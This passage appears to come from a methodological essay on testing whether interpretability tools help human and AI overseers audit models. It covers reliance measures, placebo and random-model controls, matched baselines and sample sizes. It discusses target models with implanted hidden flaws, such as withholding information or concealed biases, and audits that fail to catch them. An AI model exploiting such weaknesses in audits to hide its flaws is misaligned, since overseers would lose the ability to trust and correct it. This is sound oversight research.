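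This distinction changed how a published experiment was interpreted. Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from a law-school admission test with an AI's help. Explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the researchers suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. A general warning to trust the AI less would therefore have helped little, and Guo and colleagues suggest explanations that help people see where the AI is likely to fail.

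In Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal combination of the two barely beat the AI alone. Deference was close to the best policy, so the experiment was poorly suited to showing whether an aid supports judgement. In the reanalysis, telling people the model's accuracy reduced discrimination loss compared with heatmaps but left reliance loss about the same, although one might expect it to correct how often people follow the model.

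The main figures use a generous benchmark, because an ideal agent fitted to the raw data can memorise which of the two is right in each case. Some unpredictable errors therefore count as failures of discrimination, though Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases. They also leave explanations out of the ideal agent's information, for the same reason as in Proposition 1. For audits, the experimenter would have to add the tool's report to that information.

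### What counts as over-reliance

Researchers don't agree on what these words mean. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing views. Ten experiments took what the review calls the traditional view, which compares only the AI's advice with the final decision. Ten took the appropriateness view, which uses Schemmer and colleagues' measures. Two took the dominance view, which is about whether the technology's influence on people was beneficial or harmful. The table shows the labels that four of the eight possible sequences get under each view.

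| First verdict | Advice | Final verdict | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |

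The second row is the oddest. The dominance view describes a person who rightly changes her mind as over-relying, although beneficially.

These choices affect the numbers. In the example with 200 audits, suppose the overseer never changes a verdict that the tool agrees with. Under the traditional view, she over-relies in 44 of the 60 cases where the tool is wrong, or 73%. The appropriateness view excludes the 20 of those cases in which her initial verdict was also wrong, which leaves over-reliance in 24 of 40, or 60%. Her under-reliance rate is 11% under the traditional view and 25% under the appropriateness view, so the gap between over-reliance and under-reliance is much smaller under the second view.

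Researchers also disagree on where appropriate reliance begins. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate if the person with the AI beats both the person alone and the AI alone. The overseer in the example barely meets this standard, with 70.5% against the tool's 70%. She fails under a formula listed by Campagner (2026), which requires both RAIR and RSR to equal 1, and she over-relies under Guo and colleagues' definition.

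Another review, *Explain To Decide* (2023), notes that definitions of appropriate reliance vary. It also cites an earlier paper's warning against drawing conclusions from reliance measures that lack a benchmark. The simplest protection is to publish the number of cases in each of the eight sequences, so readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

### Evidence that comes without a verdict

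All these measures assume that the tool recommends something, but most interpretability tools don't. The overseer has to work out what a list of features or a short written description implies. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with chatbots, which may argue for both options and recommend neither. If a user accepts the argument for an option but doesn't choose it, it is unclear whether she has relied on the chatbot.

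The experimenter therefore has to fix in advance which verdict each output suggests. For a probe, she can use a threshold chosen on other targets. For text, people or models who know neither the truth nor the overseer's answers can classify each report as suggesting a flaw, suggesting no flaw, or neither. If the experimenter classifies reports after seeing the results, she can describe almost any mistake as misuse. When an overseer answers wrongly after an ambiguous report, the experimenter can call the mistake deference by deciding that the report suggested that answer, or stubbornness by deciding that it suggested the opposite.

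The classification also has to account for how common flaws are. Suppose 5% of models have a flaw, and a cue appears in 80% of flawed models and 20% of sound ones. The cue raises the chance of a flaw from 5% to about 17%, but if passing a flawed model is as bad as flagging a sound one, the overseer should still pass the model. An experimenter who had classified the cue as "flag" would wrongly record that the overseer had rejected the tool's advice.

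Asking for probabilities avoids this. One of the formulas in Campagner's list divides the change in the overseer's estimate by the change that the advice called for:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

If the overseer starts at 5% and the evidence supports 17%, a final estimate of 17% has a weight of 1. An estimate of 60% has a weight of more than 4, which means that she has greatly overreacted to the cue. (The formula ignores direction, so the experimenter must check separately that she moved the right way.)

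Using a tool's evidence and accepting its conclusions may also be different habits. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants who reported relying more on an AI system followed its advice more often (r = 0.43) and used its explanations somewhat more often (r = 0.26). Those who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the system less. These are only correlations, but they suggest that experimenters should record whether overseers consult the evidence as well as whether they agree with the tool.

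### When the tool and the target can both be wrong

In most studies of AI advice, one system gives an answer that is either right or wrong. An interpretability tool adds a second source of error, because its report about the target model may be wrong even when the model's answer is right.

Suppose a target model diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, and a tool reports which part of the image each diagnosis depended on. The model should rely on a shadow in the lung, but it sometimes relies on a hospital tag in the corner.

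| | Diagnosis right | Diagnosis wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report accurate | The target used the shadow and the tool reports the shadow. The overseer has good reason to accept. | The target used the tag and the tool reports the tag. The overseer has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. |
| Report inaccurate | The target used the shadow but the tool reports the tag. The overseer may reject a correct diagnosis. | The target used the tag but the tool reports the shadow. The overseer may accept a wrong diagnosis. |

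An overseer who defers to the tool does well in the top row and badly in the bottom row. The bottom right case is the most dangerous because the tool gives a sound reason for an answer that the target reached another way.

The table covers only the simplest version of each combination. A target that relied on the tag may still be right by luck, and an accurate report then gives the overseer a reason to distrust a correct diagnosis. She could reasonably reject the model and accept this answer, so the experimenter has to decide whether to score her verdict on the answer or on the model. An inaccurate report can also lead to the right verdict by accident, and RAIR would count that as good reliance. Experimenters can distinguish these cases by recording both whether the report was accurate and whether it pointed to the right verdict.

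There is less evidence on the bottom row than on the top. According to *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), a poor explanation of a wrong answer may alert people to the error, while a credible one may persuade them to accept it. But the study's explanations always supported the AI's answer, so it left bad explanations of correct answers to future research. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an earlier finding that when an AI's decision is right but its explanation is flawed, most people try to reconcile the two instead of doubting the decision. This suggests that the bottom left case may do less harm than expected, at least when the overseer has some reason to think the answer is right.

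According to Raees and Papangelis, Morrison and colleagues extended the appropriateness view to cover incorrect explanations. In that experiment, people classified birds with an AI's help, and incorrect explanations made them less accurate, especially if they weren't experts. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the incorrect explanations as logically inconsistent with the picture. People can catch such mistakes by looking at the bird, but they have no comparable way to see that a report misdescribes a network's internals.

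### Planting wrong outputs at a known rate

Baer and colleagues tested explanations that were wrong about the model itself. They simulated a classifier that sorted line graphs into two classes, so they knew which stretch of each graph determined the classifier's output. A heatmap on the graph overlapped this stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group. After 20 training examples with feedback, 200 participants predicted the classifier's output for 20 new graphs.

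People were less accurate with heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct ones. Accuracy did not drop further between 70% and 55%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Participants' ratings of the explanations correlated with their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. People who see partly wrong explanations may therefore have little sense of how much they understand. Some participants predicted the classifier's outputs well but described the wrong pattern when asked what it used.

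This was a prediction task, so it doesn't show whether people would have followed a wrong verdict. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) had 249 participants answer multiple-choice logic questions, first alone and then with an AI's advice that was deliberately wrong on two questions in every six. Some participants also saw highlights of the passages that mattered most to a model, but these did not improve appropriate reliance. People who overestimated their own performance followed the advice less than others. Showing participants their mistakes in a tutorial corrected these self-assessments, but it made reliance worse among people who had underestimated themselves.

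An audit could combine the two ideas. The overseer would give a first verdict on a target whose status the experimenter knows. She would then see the tool's report on that target, except in a randomly chosen 20% of cases, where she would see its report on a different target with the opposite status. Swapped reports have the same style and fluency as real ones, and if both targets have answered the same prompts, few irrelevant details should reveal the swap. In the secret-knowledge experiment by Cywiński and colleagues, reports from a model without the secret served as a similar placebo.

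Random swaps make it easier to tell poor use of the tool from a difficult case, because different overseers see correct and incorrect reports on the same target. Natural errors don't allow this comparison as easily, since a tool is likely to fail on the hardest cases, where the overseer is also most likely to be wrong. Natural errors are still worth analysing separately, because they may be easier or harder to notice than swapped reports. They also add to the total error rate. If the tool misjudges 15% of flawed targets and 15% of sound ones, swapping 20% of its reports makes 29% of them wrong (12% from unswapped reports and 17% from swapped ones).

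The tool's error rate affects what the experiment can show. Schemmer and colleagues selected reviews so that half of the advice was wrong, which yields plenty of cases for measuring RSR. But people who learn that a tool is wrong half the time have good reason to ignore it, and they might behave differently with one that is wrong 5% of the time. An experimenter could give one group a tool with a 10% error rate and another a tool with a 40% error rate, and tell each group the figure. Overseers who weigh the evidence should follow the second tool less often than the first, while those who defer will follow either one.

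Asking overseers for a first verdict is one of the "cognitive forcing functions" listed by He and colleagues, small obstacles that make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca and colleagues found in a 2021 study that such obstacles reduce over-reliance. The judge-advisor sequence may therefore make overseers look less deferential than they would be in an office where they read the tool's report first. The effect may not be large. In an experiment on predicting re-arrest that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, the original researchers had found no clear difference in accuracy between people who gave a first estimate and people who saw the AI's prediction at once. An easy way to check for the effect is to add a third group that sees the tool's report at once.

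### Do explanations make people less deferential?

In several experiments, explanations mainly led people to follow more advice, rather than helping them reject bad advice as is commonly hoped. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it gave its advice in separate parts. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference well within chance. The paper cautions that the gain in appropriate reliance isn't evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

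In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), RAIR was 0.3% to 32.9% higher with explanations that included examples than with explanations based on features alone (99% confidence interval), but RSR was 1.0% to 24.6% lower with them than with no explanation (95% interval). The intervals are wide and the comparison groups differ, but this pattern would be expected if examples made all advice more persuasive. In the apartment study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw a price model's formula likewise corrected its worst mistake less.

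Other results are more favourable. Schemmer and colleagues' highlights raised RAIR without clearly lowering RSR. Their summary of earlier work lists positive, negative and null effects, sometimes for the same type of explanation. In the experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed, which covered interventions of all kinds, appropriate reliance improved in seven, worsened in five and did not clearly change in six.

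The effort of checking explanations may account for some of this variation. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that earlier studies found no benefit from explanations because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. When the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check, people have a reason to check it. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) goes further, arguing that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the advice. A Microsoft review of about 50 papers (2024) lists explanations designed for verification among the measures that reduce over-reliance.

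If this is right, interpretability tools should do best when an overseer can check their reports by questioning the target. If a tool reports that the target privately believes it is being tested, she can't check this by questioning the target. Errors in such reports are much harder to catch, so experimenters should expect overseers to defer more to these reports.

### AI systems as overseers

The formulas for RAIR and RSR apply unchanged to an AI overseer, since they use only a first verdict, the tool's verdict and a final verdict. Advice can lead language models to abandon correct answers, as it did when Claude Sonnet 4 judged cases after hearing from a single adviser. But the studies that established RAIR and RSR had human participants, and some of their assumptions need checking for AI overseers.

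RAIR assumes that a changed verdict is due to the tool, but a language model may change its answer just because it is asked again. Suppose an AI overseer corrects 30% of its wrong verdicts after reading the tool's report, but also corrects 20% when asked to reconsider without a report. Only 10 percentage points of its RAIR are then attributable to the tool. Human overseers need the same control, though it matters more for a model whose answers vary from sample to sample. An instruction to use the tool's findings may also produce deference that the overseer would not otherwise show.

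Open-ended audits fit the sequence less well because they have no single moment of advice. An AI investigator calls a tool many times, and each report affects what it asks next. In AuditBench, some investigators spent their questions on irrelevant ideas from a tool's summaries, and comparing their final verdicts with the tool's would miss most of that influence. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking reliance over a whole interaction, for example by measuring how much early suggestions affect later decisions. An experimenter could stop an investigation at fixed points and ask for a ranked list of hypotheses with probabilities, then see when a report led the investigator to rank the right hypothesis higher or drop it.

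AI overseers can also be tested more directly than people, because they can repeat a case without remembering it. The experimenter can save an investigation just before the tool's report arrives, then continue it from that point with the correct report, with a swapped one, and with none. An overseer that defers will reach whichever verdict the report suggests. One that weighs evidence will follow the correct report more often than the swapped one, and the runs without a report show what it would have concluded anyway. However, even a thousand runs of one model are evidence about only that model, and another may defer much more or much less.

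## Comparison conditions and sample sizes

Suppose AI investigators find a hidden flaw in 45% of audits with an interpretability tool and in 35% without it. The ten-point difference might come from the tool's evidence about the model's internals, but it might also come from the extra text the investigator reads, the extra compute used to produce that text, or a prompt that mentions a tool and so encourages the investigator to keep looking. With only 50 audits in each condition, the difference could easily be due to chance.

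Each comparison condition removes a different rival explanation.

| Comparison condition | Rival explanation it removes |
| --- | --- |
| No tool | The overseer would have done as well anyway |
| Placebo tool | Any plausible-looking report would have helped |
| Same tool on a randomly initialised model | The report reflects the input text or the architecture, not what the target learned |
| Black-box tool with the same budget | The same time and computing spent on outputs would have helped as much |

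Comparing oversight with and without the tool gives the basic measure of uplift, but only if the two conditions are otherwise the same. In a blog post on experiments with AI advice, Jessica Hullman notes that some studies gave participants feedback after each decision in one condition but not in another. A gain in such a study could come from the feedback.

### Placebo tools

People are more likely to agree to a request that comes with a reason, even an empty one. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and Krémer tested whether the same is true of explanations from software. Thirty people used a prototype that recommended food, with no explanation, a real explanation, or a "placebic" one that conveyed no information. The placebic explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as the real ones. A study this small can't show that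 the two are equivalent, and it measured trust rather than accuracy. But the result is a good reason not to assume that when people do better with an explanation than without one, the explanation's content caused the gain.

A placebo has to look plausible. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. An obviously useless placebo might therefore make overseers underestimate the model, and the real tool would look better by comparison.

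A placebo can be real output about a different target, like the swapped reports that test for deference. But the experimenter should pick that target at random, not for its opposite status. If half of the targets are flawed, the report then supports the right verdict about half the time, so it gives no information about the target being judged.

Uninformative output can also do harm, as it did in the secret-word experiment by Cywiński and colleagues. Suppose investigators succeed in 35% of audits without a tool, 25% with a placebo and 36% with the real tool. The content of the reports raises success by 11 percentage points over the placebo, but the uplift over no tool is only one point. Researchers need all three scores to measure both differences.

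### Randomly initialised models

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, since many of its methods produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. The paper recommends applying the same method to randomised copies of the model and calculating

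p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained model) / (1 + number of random copies)

If three of 100 copies do as well as the trained model, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least 20 copies, and with exactly 20, the trained model must beat all of them (1/21 = 0.048).

In one test, the researchers trained linear probes on the language model BERT's activations for 1,000 sentences to detect whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing. None did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT, presumably because words such as "awful" indicate the sentiment and can still be detected after passing through random layers. When the probes identified parts of speech instead, those on the middle layers did beat those on the random copies, although by much less than they beat guessing.

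Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of those models. For each autoencoder, a language model wrote labels for 100 features and then used the labels to predict which words activated each feature. In many settings, the labels worked about as well for random models as for trained ones. The labels were close to useless when the researchers fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each word.

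Features from random models tended to respond to one or a few specific words, while those from trained models became less tied to single words in later layers, a difference the scores did not capture. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a good average labelling score is poor evidence that autoencoders have learned something from trained models, not that they learn nothing.

Another option is to randomise the tool. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) held parts of the autoencoder at or near their random starting values while the rest trained normally. These partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. For making targeted edits to the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. An auditing experiment could give one group of investigators a partly random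 autoencoder and another group a fully trained one. If the first group did as well as the second, the learned features would be very unlikely to explain any benefit from the tool, though access to the activations still might.

None of these studies involved an overseer. An experimenter could use a random model in an audit by running a randomised copy of the target on the same prompts and giving the investigator the tool's report on that copy. The investigator would still talk to the real target, since a random model can't hold a conversation. If investigators did as well with this report as with the report on the real target, that would suggest that the tool mostly passes on the content of the prompts.

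A random model is a demanding control only if the tool suits it. An autoencoder fitted to the trained target would probably produce gibberish on a random copy, and outperforming gibberish would prove little. The experimenter should therefore train a new autoencoder on the random copy, as Heap and colleagues did. If the behaviour being studied was implanted, the model from before the implanting is often a better control, because it differs from the target in little else.

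### Black-box tools with the same budget

In a hypothetical study, investigators with chat alone succeed in 35% of audits using 25,000 tokens each. Investigators with an interpretability tool succeed in 45% using the same number of tokens, but the tool itself uses computing equivalent to another 75,000. Internal evidence therefore appears to add ten percentage points. If investigators with chat alone reach 44% when they have 100,000 tokens, internal evidence adds only one point for the same computing.

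The resource to match depends on what is scarce in practice, which may be reading time for a human auditor and compute or the number of queries to the target for an AI investigator. Unequal budgets can favour either condition, and in AuditBench they favoured some of the black-box tools. Running both conditions at several budgets is better still, because a tool may help only when the overseer has little time.

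A simple baseline can be surprisingly strong. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compares two ways of finding how one model behaves differently from another. Both start from the two models' replies to 1,000 real user prompts. In the simple method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of replies. The researchers then group similar differences and have a language model summarise each group. In the other method, they run the replies through a separate model with a sparse autoencoder and look for features that are active more often on one model's replies than on the other's.

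The two methods' findings were about equally accurate on 500 new prompts, but the methods tended to detect different things. Only the simple method found that a model trained to give risky financial advice had begun writing much shorter replies (68 tokens on average, down from 496). When a new version of Gemini used more tables, the simple method reported this directly, while the autoencoder method reported more pipe and hyphen characters.

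This is evidence against assuming that an autoencoder adds something, but we can learn little from it about internal evidence, because the autoencoder never processed the activations of the models being compared. Neither method revealed that one target assumed its users were women. The assumption never appeared in the target's replies to these prompts, and Kempf and colleagues think a method with access to its internals might have found it.

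Studies also need to compare a white-box tool with simpler white-box tools. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained linear probes on sparse-autoencoder features and on raw activations to predict whether an AI agent needed to call an external function, such as a search, and how risky the call would be. The right-hand column gives the accuracy of always choosing the most common answer, calculated from their published error counts for the autoencoder probes.

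| Prediction and model | Raw activations | Autoencoder features | Most common answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call needed, Gemma 3 27B | 81.0% | 71.4% | 50.9% |
| Call needed, GPT-OSS 20B | 81.8% | 75.3% | 51.5% |
| Risk level, Gemma 3 27B | 96.3% | 88.5% | 86.7% |
| Risk level, GPT-OSS 20B | 94.0% | 90.3% | 88.8% |

Probes on raw activations did better than autoencoder probes in every comparison on the first benchmark. The autoencoder probes classified risk with 90% accuracy, less than two percentage points better than calling every action low-risk. Tatsat and Shater acknowledge that the comparison is preliminary, and the two kinds of probe had slightly different test sets. On a second benchmark, raw activations did better in three of four comparisons.

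Tatsat and Shater keep the autoencoder because its labelled features let an operator see what triggered a warning. That benefit could justify losing a few points of accuracy. But this is a claim about overseers, so testing it would require comparing operators who see only the raw probe's warning with operators who see the autoencoder probe's warning and the features behind it.

### Equal effort and held-out targets

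If a research team spends weeks on a new tool but only an afternoon on the baseline, the measured uplift partly reflects the difference in effort. The baseline sometimes has the advantage instead, because people have had years to learn how to prompt language models and may try a new white-box tool only with its default settings. A tool's failure in such an experiment is weak evidence about what it could do.

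Using the same settings for every condition can be unfair, because settings that suit one may handicap another. Korznikov and colleagues used the same training settings for all their autoencoders, which is a sensible way to isolate one change, but it would be fairer to allow each condition the same number of tuning attempts. This is fairly easy with AI investigators, because the experimenter can give an AI agent one night to improve the tool condition and another to improve the baseline. Karvonen and colleagues searched overnight for better tool settings, which made their null result more convincing.

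Tuning a tool can make it look helpful even when it has no effect. Suppose investigators succeed 35% of the time with or without the tool, and a researcher tries ten settings, with 100 independent runs of each, and keeps the best. Each measured success rate has a standard error of nearly five points, so the best setting will score about seven points above the true rate on average. This gain is entirely due to chance and will disappear on new runs.

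New runs on the same targets would remove the effect of luck, but a tool fitted to those targets would keep its advantage. Researchers therefore need to test on targets that nobody used during development. They should hold out whole behaviours, because a tool tuned on one version of a flattering model also has an advantage on the other versions. With AuditBench, for example, a team could develop its tool on four of the behaviours and test it on the other ten, which cover 40 targets.

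### How many runs an experiment needs

To plan an experiment, the researcher chooses the smallest improvement worth detecting. For a rise from a success rate of p₁ to p₂, the approximate number of independent runs in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5% when the tool has no effect. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. For a rise from 35% to 45%:

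n = 7.84 × (0.2275 + 0.2475) / 0.10² ≈ 373

| Rise in success rate | Runs needed in each condition |
| --- | --- |
| 35% to 40% | About 1,470 |
| 35% to 45% | About 370 |
| 35% to 55% | About 90 |
| 35% to 65% | About 40 |

Halving the improvement that an experiment must detect roughly quadruples the number of runs it needs. This is why experiments with expert human auditors are so often inconclusive. With ten teams in each condition, a tool would have to raise the success rate from 35% to nearly 90% for the experiment to have a good chance of detecting the improvement.

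### Repeated runs on the same target

The formula assumes independent runs, but 16 investigations of one model are not independent, because some models are easier to catch than others. In AuditBench, investigators with chat alone nearly always caught the models that withhold information to protect animals and almost never caught one biased against AI regulation, so a seventeenth run on either would have added very little information.

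Let K be the number of targets and m the number of runs on each target in each condition. Let ρ be the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between targets. If the two conditions use different targets, the effective number of independent runs in each is

effective runs = Km / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 56 targets, 16 runs per target and an assumed ρ of 0.3, the 896 runs are equivalent to 896/5.5, or about 163, independent runs. This is less than half the required number, although the raw count is more than twice that number. More runs on the same 56 targets would barely help, because even an infinite number would be equivalent to only 56/0.3, or about 187, independent runs.

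Using the same targets in both conditions helps a great deal. A hard target then lowers both scores, and most of its effect cancels when the researcher subtracts one from the other. How much cancels depends on r, the correlation across targets between success with the tool and success without it:

effective runs = K / [ρ(1 − r) + (1 − ρ)/m]

| 56 targets per condition, 16 runs on each | Effective runs | Smallest rise from 35% with an 80% chance of detection |
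| --- | --- | --- |
| Different targets in each condition | 163 | 15 points |
| Same targets, r = 0.5 | 289 | 11 points |
| Same targets, r = 0.8 | 540 | 8 points |

The correlation is lower when a tool helps with some targets and hurts with others, as several of AuditBench's tools did. Even so, pairing has no drawback when the investigators are AI systems that don't remember earlier runs. With r = 0.8, the 40 held-out targets would still provide about 386 effective runs, just enough to detect a ten-point rise.

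Adding targets helps more than adding runs. Spreading the same 896 runs over 112 targets would raise the effective number of runs from 540 to about 760. But the new targets need to differ substantially from the existing ones. Four versions of the same behaviour have a lot in common, so AuditBench's 56 targets provide less information than 56 unrelated ones would.

The researcher can simply calculate the success rate on each target with and without the tool, and treat the 56 differences as the data. If she only wants to know about these 56 models, she can ignore the variation between targets, and 896 runs are plenty. Usually, though, she wants to know whether the tool would help with a new model, so she has to account for that variation.

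The same difficulty arises when human participants each make many judgements. Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions from 32 students, or about 68 each. If differences between students accounted for only 5% of the variation, an average over those predictions would be about as precise as an average over 500 independent predictions.

### Outcomes, grading and cost

An experimenter who measures success, speed, confidence and the number of false leads can usually find something that improved. With five independent outcomes and a useless tool, the chance of at least one false positive is about 23%. Before the experiment, she should name one main outcome, the number of runs and the rules for excluding runs. If she tests five tools and wants to keep the overall risk near 5%, she can test each at the 1% significance level, but she will need about 555 independent runs per condition instead of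 373.

The grader shouldn't know which condition a report comes from. Suppose 20% of reports are borderline, and a grader who expects the tool to work passes 60% of these when the investigator had the tool and 40% when the investigator did not. Grading alone then creates an apparent uplift of four percentage points. Language models that grade reports may have similar biases. A report that mentions "feature 4,312" reveals that the investigator had the tool, so investigators should submit their conclusions separately, without describing how they reached them. The experimenter can check whether this worked by asking the grader to guess the condition.

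Readers also need to know when methods fail. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper showed that both were partly right, but differences in method had made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, criticisms and negative results, and gradually turn good practice into shared guidelines. Examples include testing methods on random models, using held-out data, and reporting cases where a method fails. They also warn against treating such guidelines as a checklist that proves a study is sound. This seems right, since a study could do all of these things and still compare its tool with a weak baseline.

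A study should also report how much computation the tool and the baseline each required. Each of Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders took about 12 hours to train on one high-end graphics processor, so retraining one for each of 20 random copies of a model would take about 240 hours. Many other controls require much less computation. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, several require no more than running the model once.

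For a tool that works, the most useful figure may be the cost per additional success. If a tool adds $5 to the cost of an audit and raises the success rate by ten percentage points, each extra flaw found costs $50. A black-box condition with a matched budget shows whether spending the same $5 on more conversation with the target would find more flaws or fewer.
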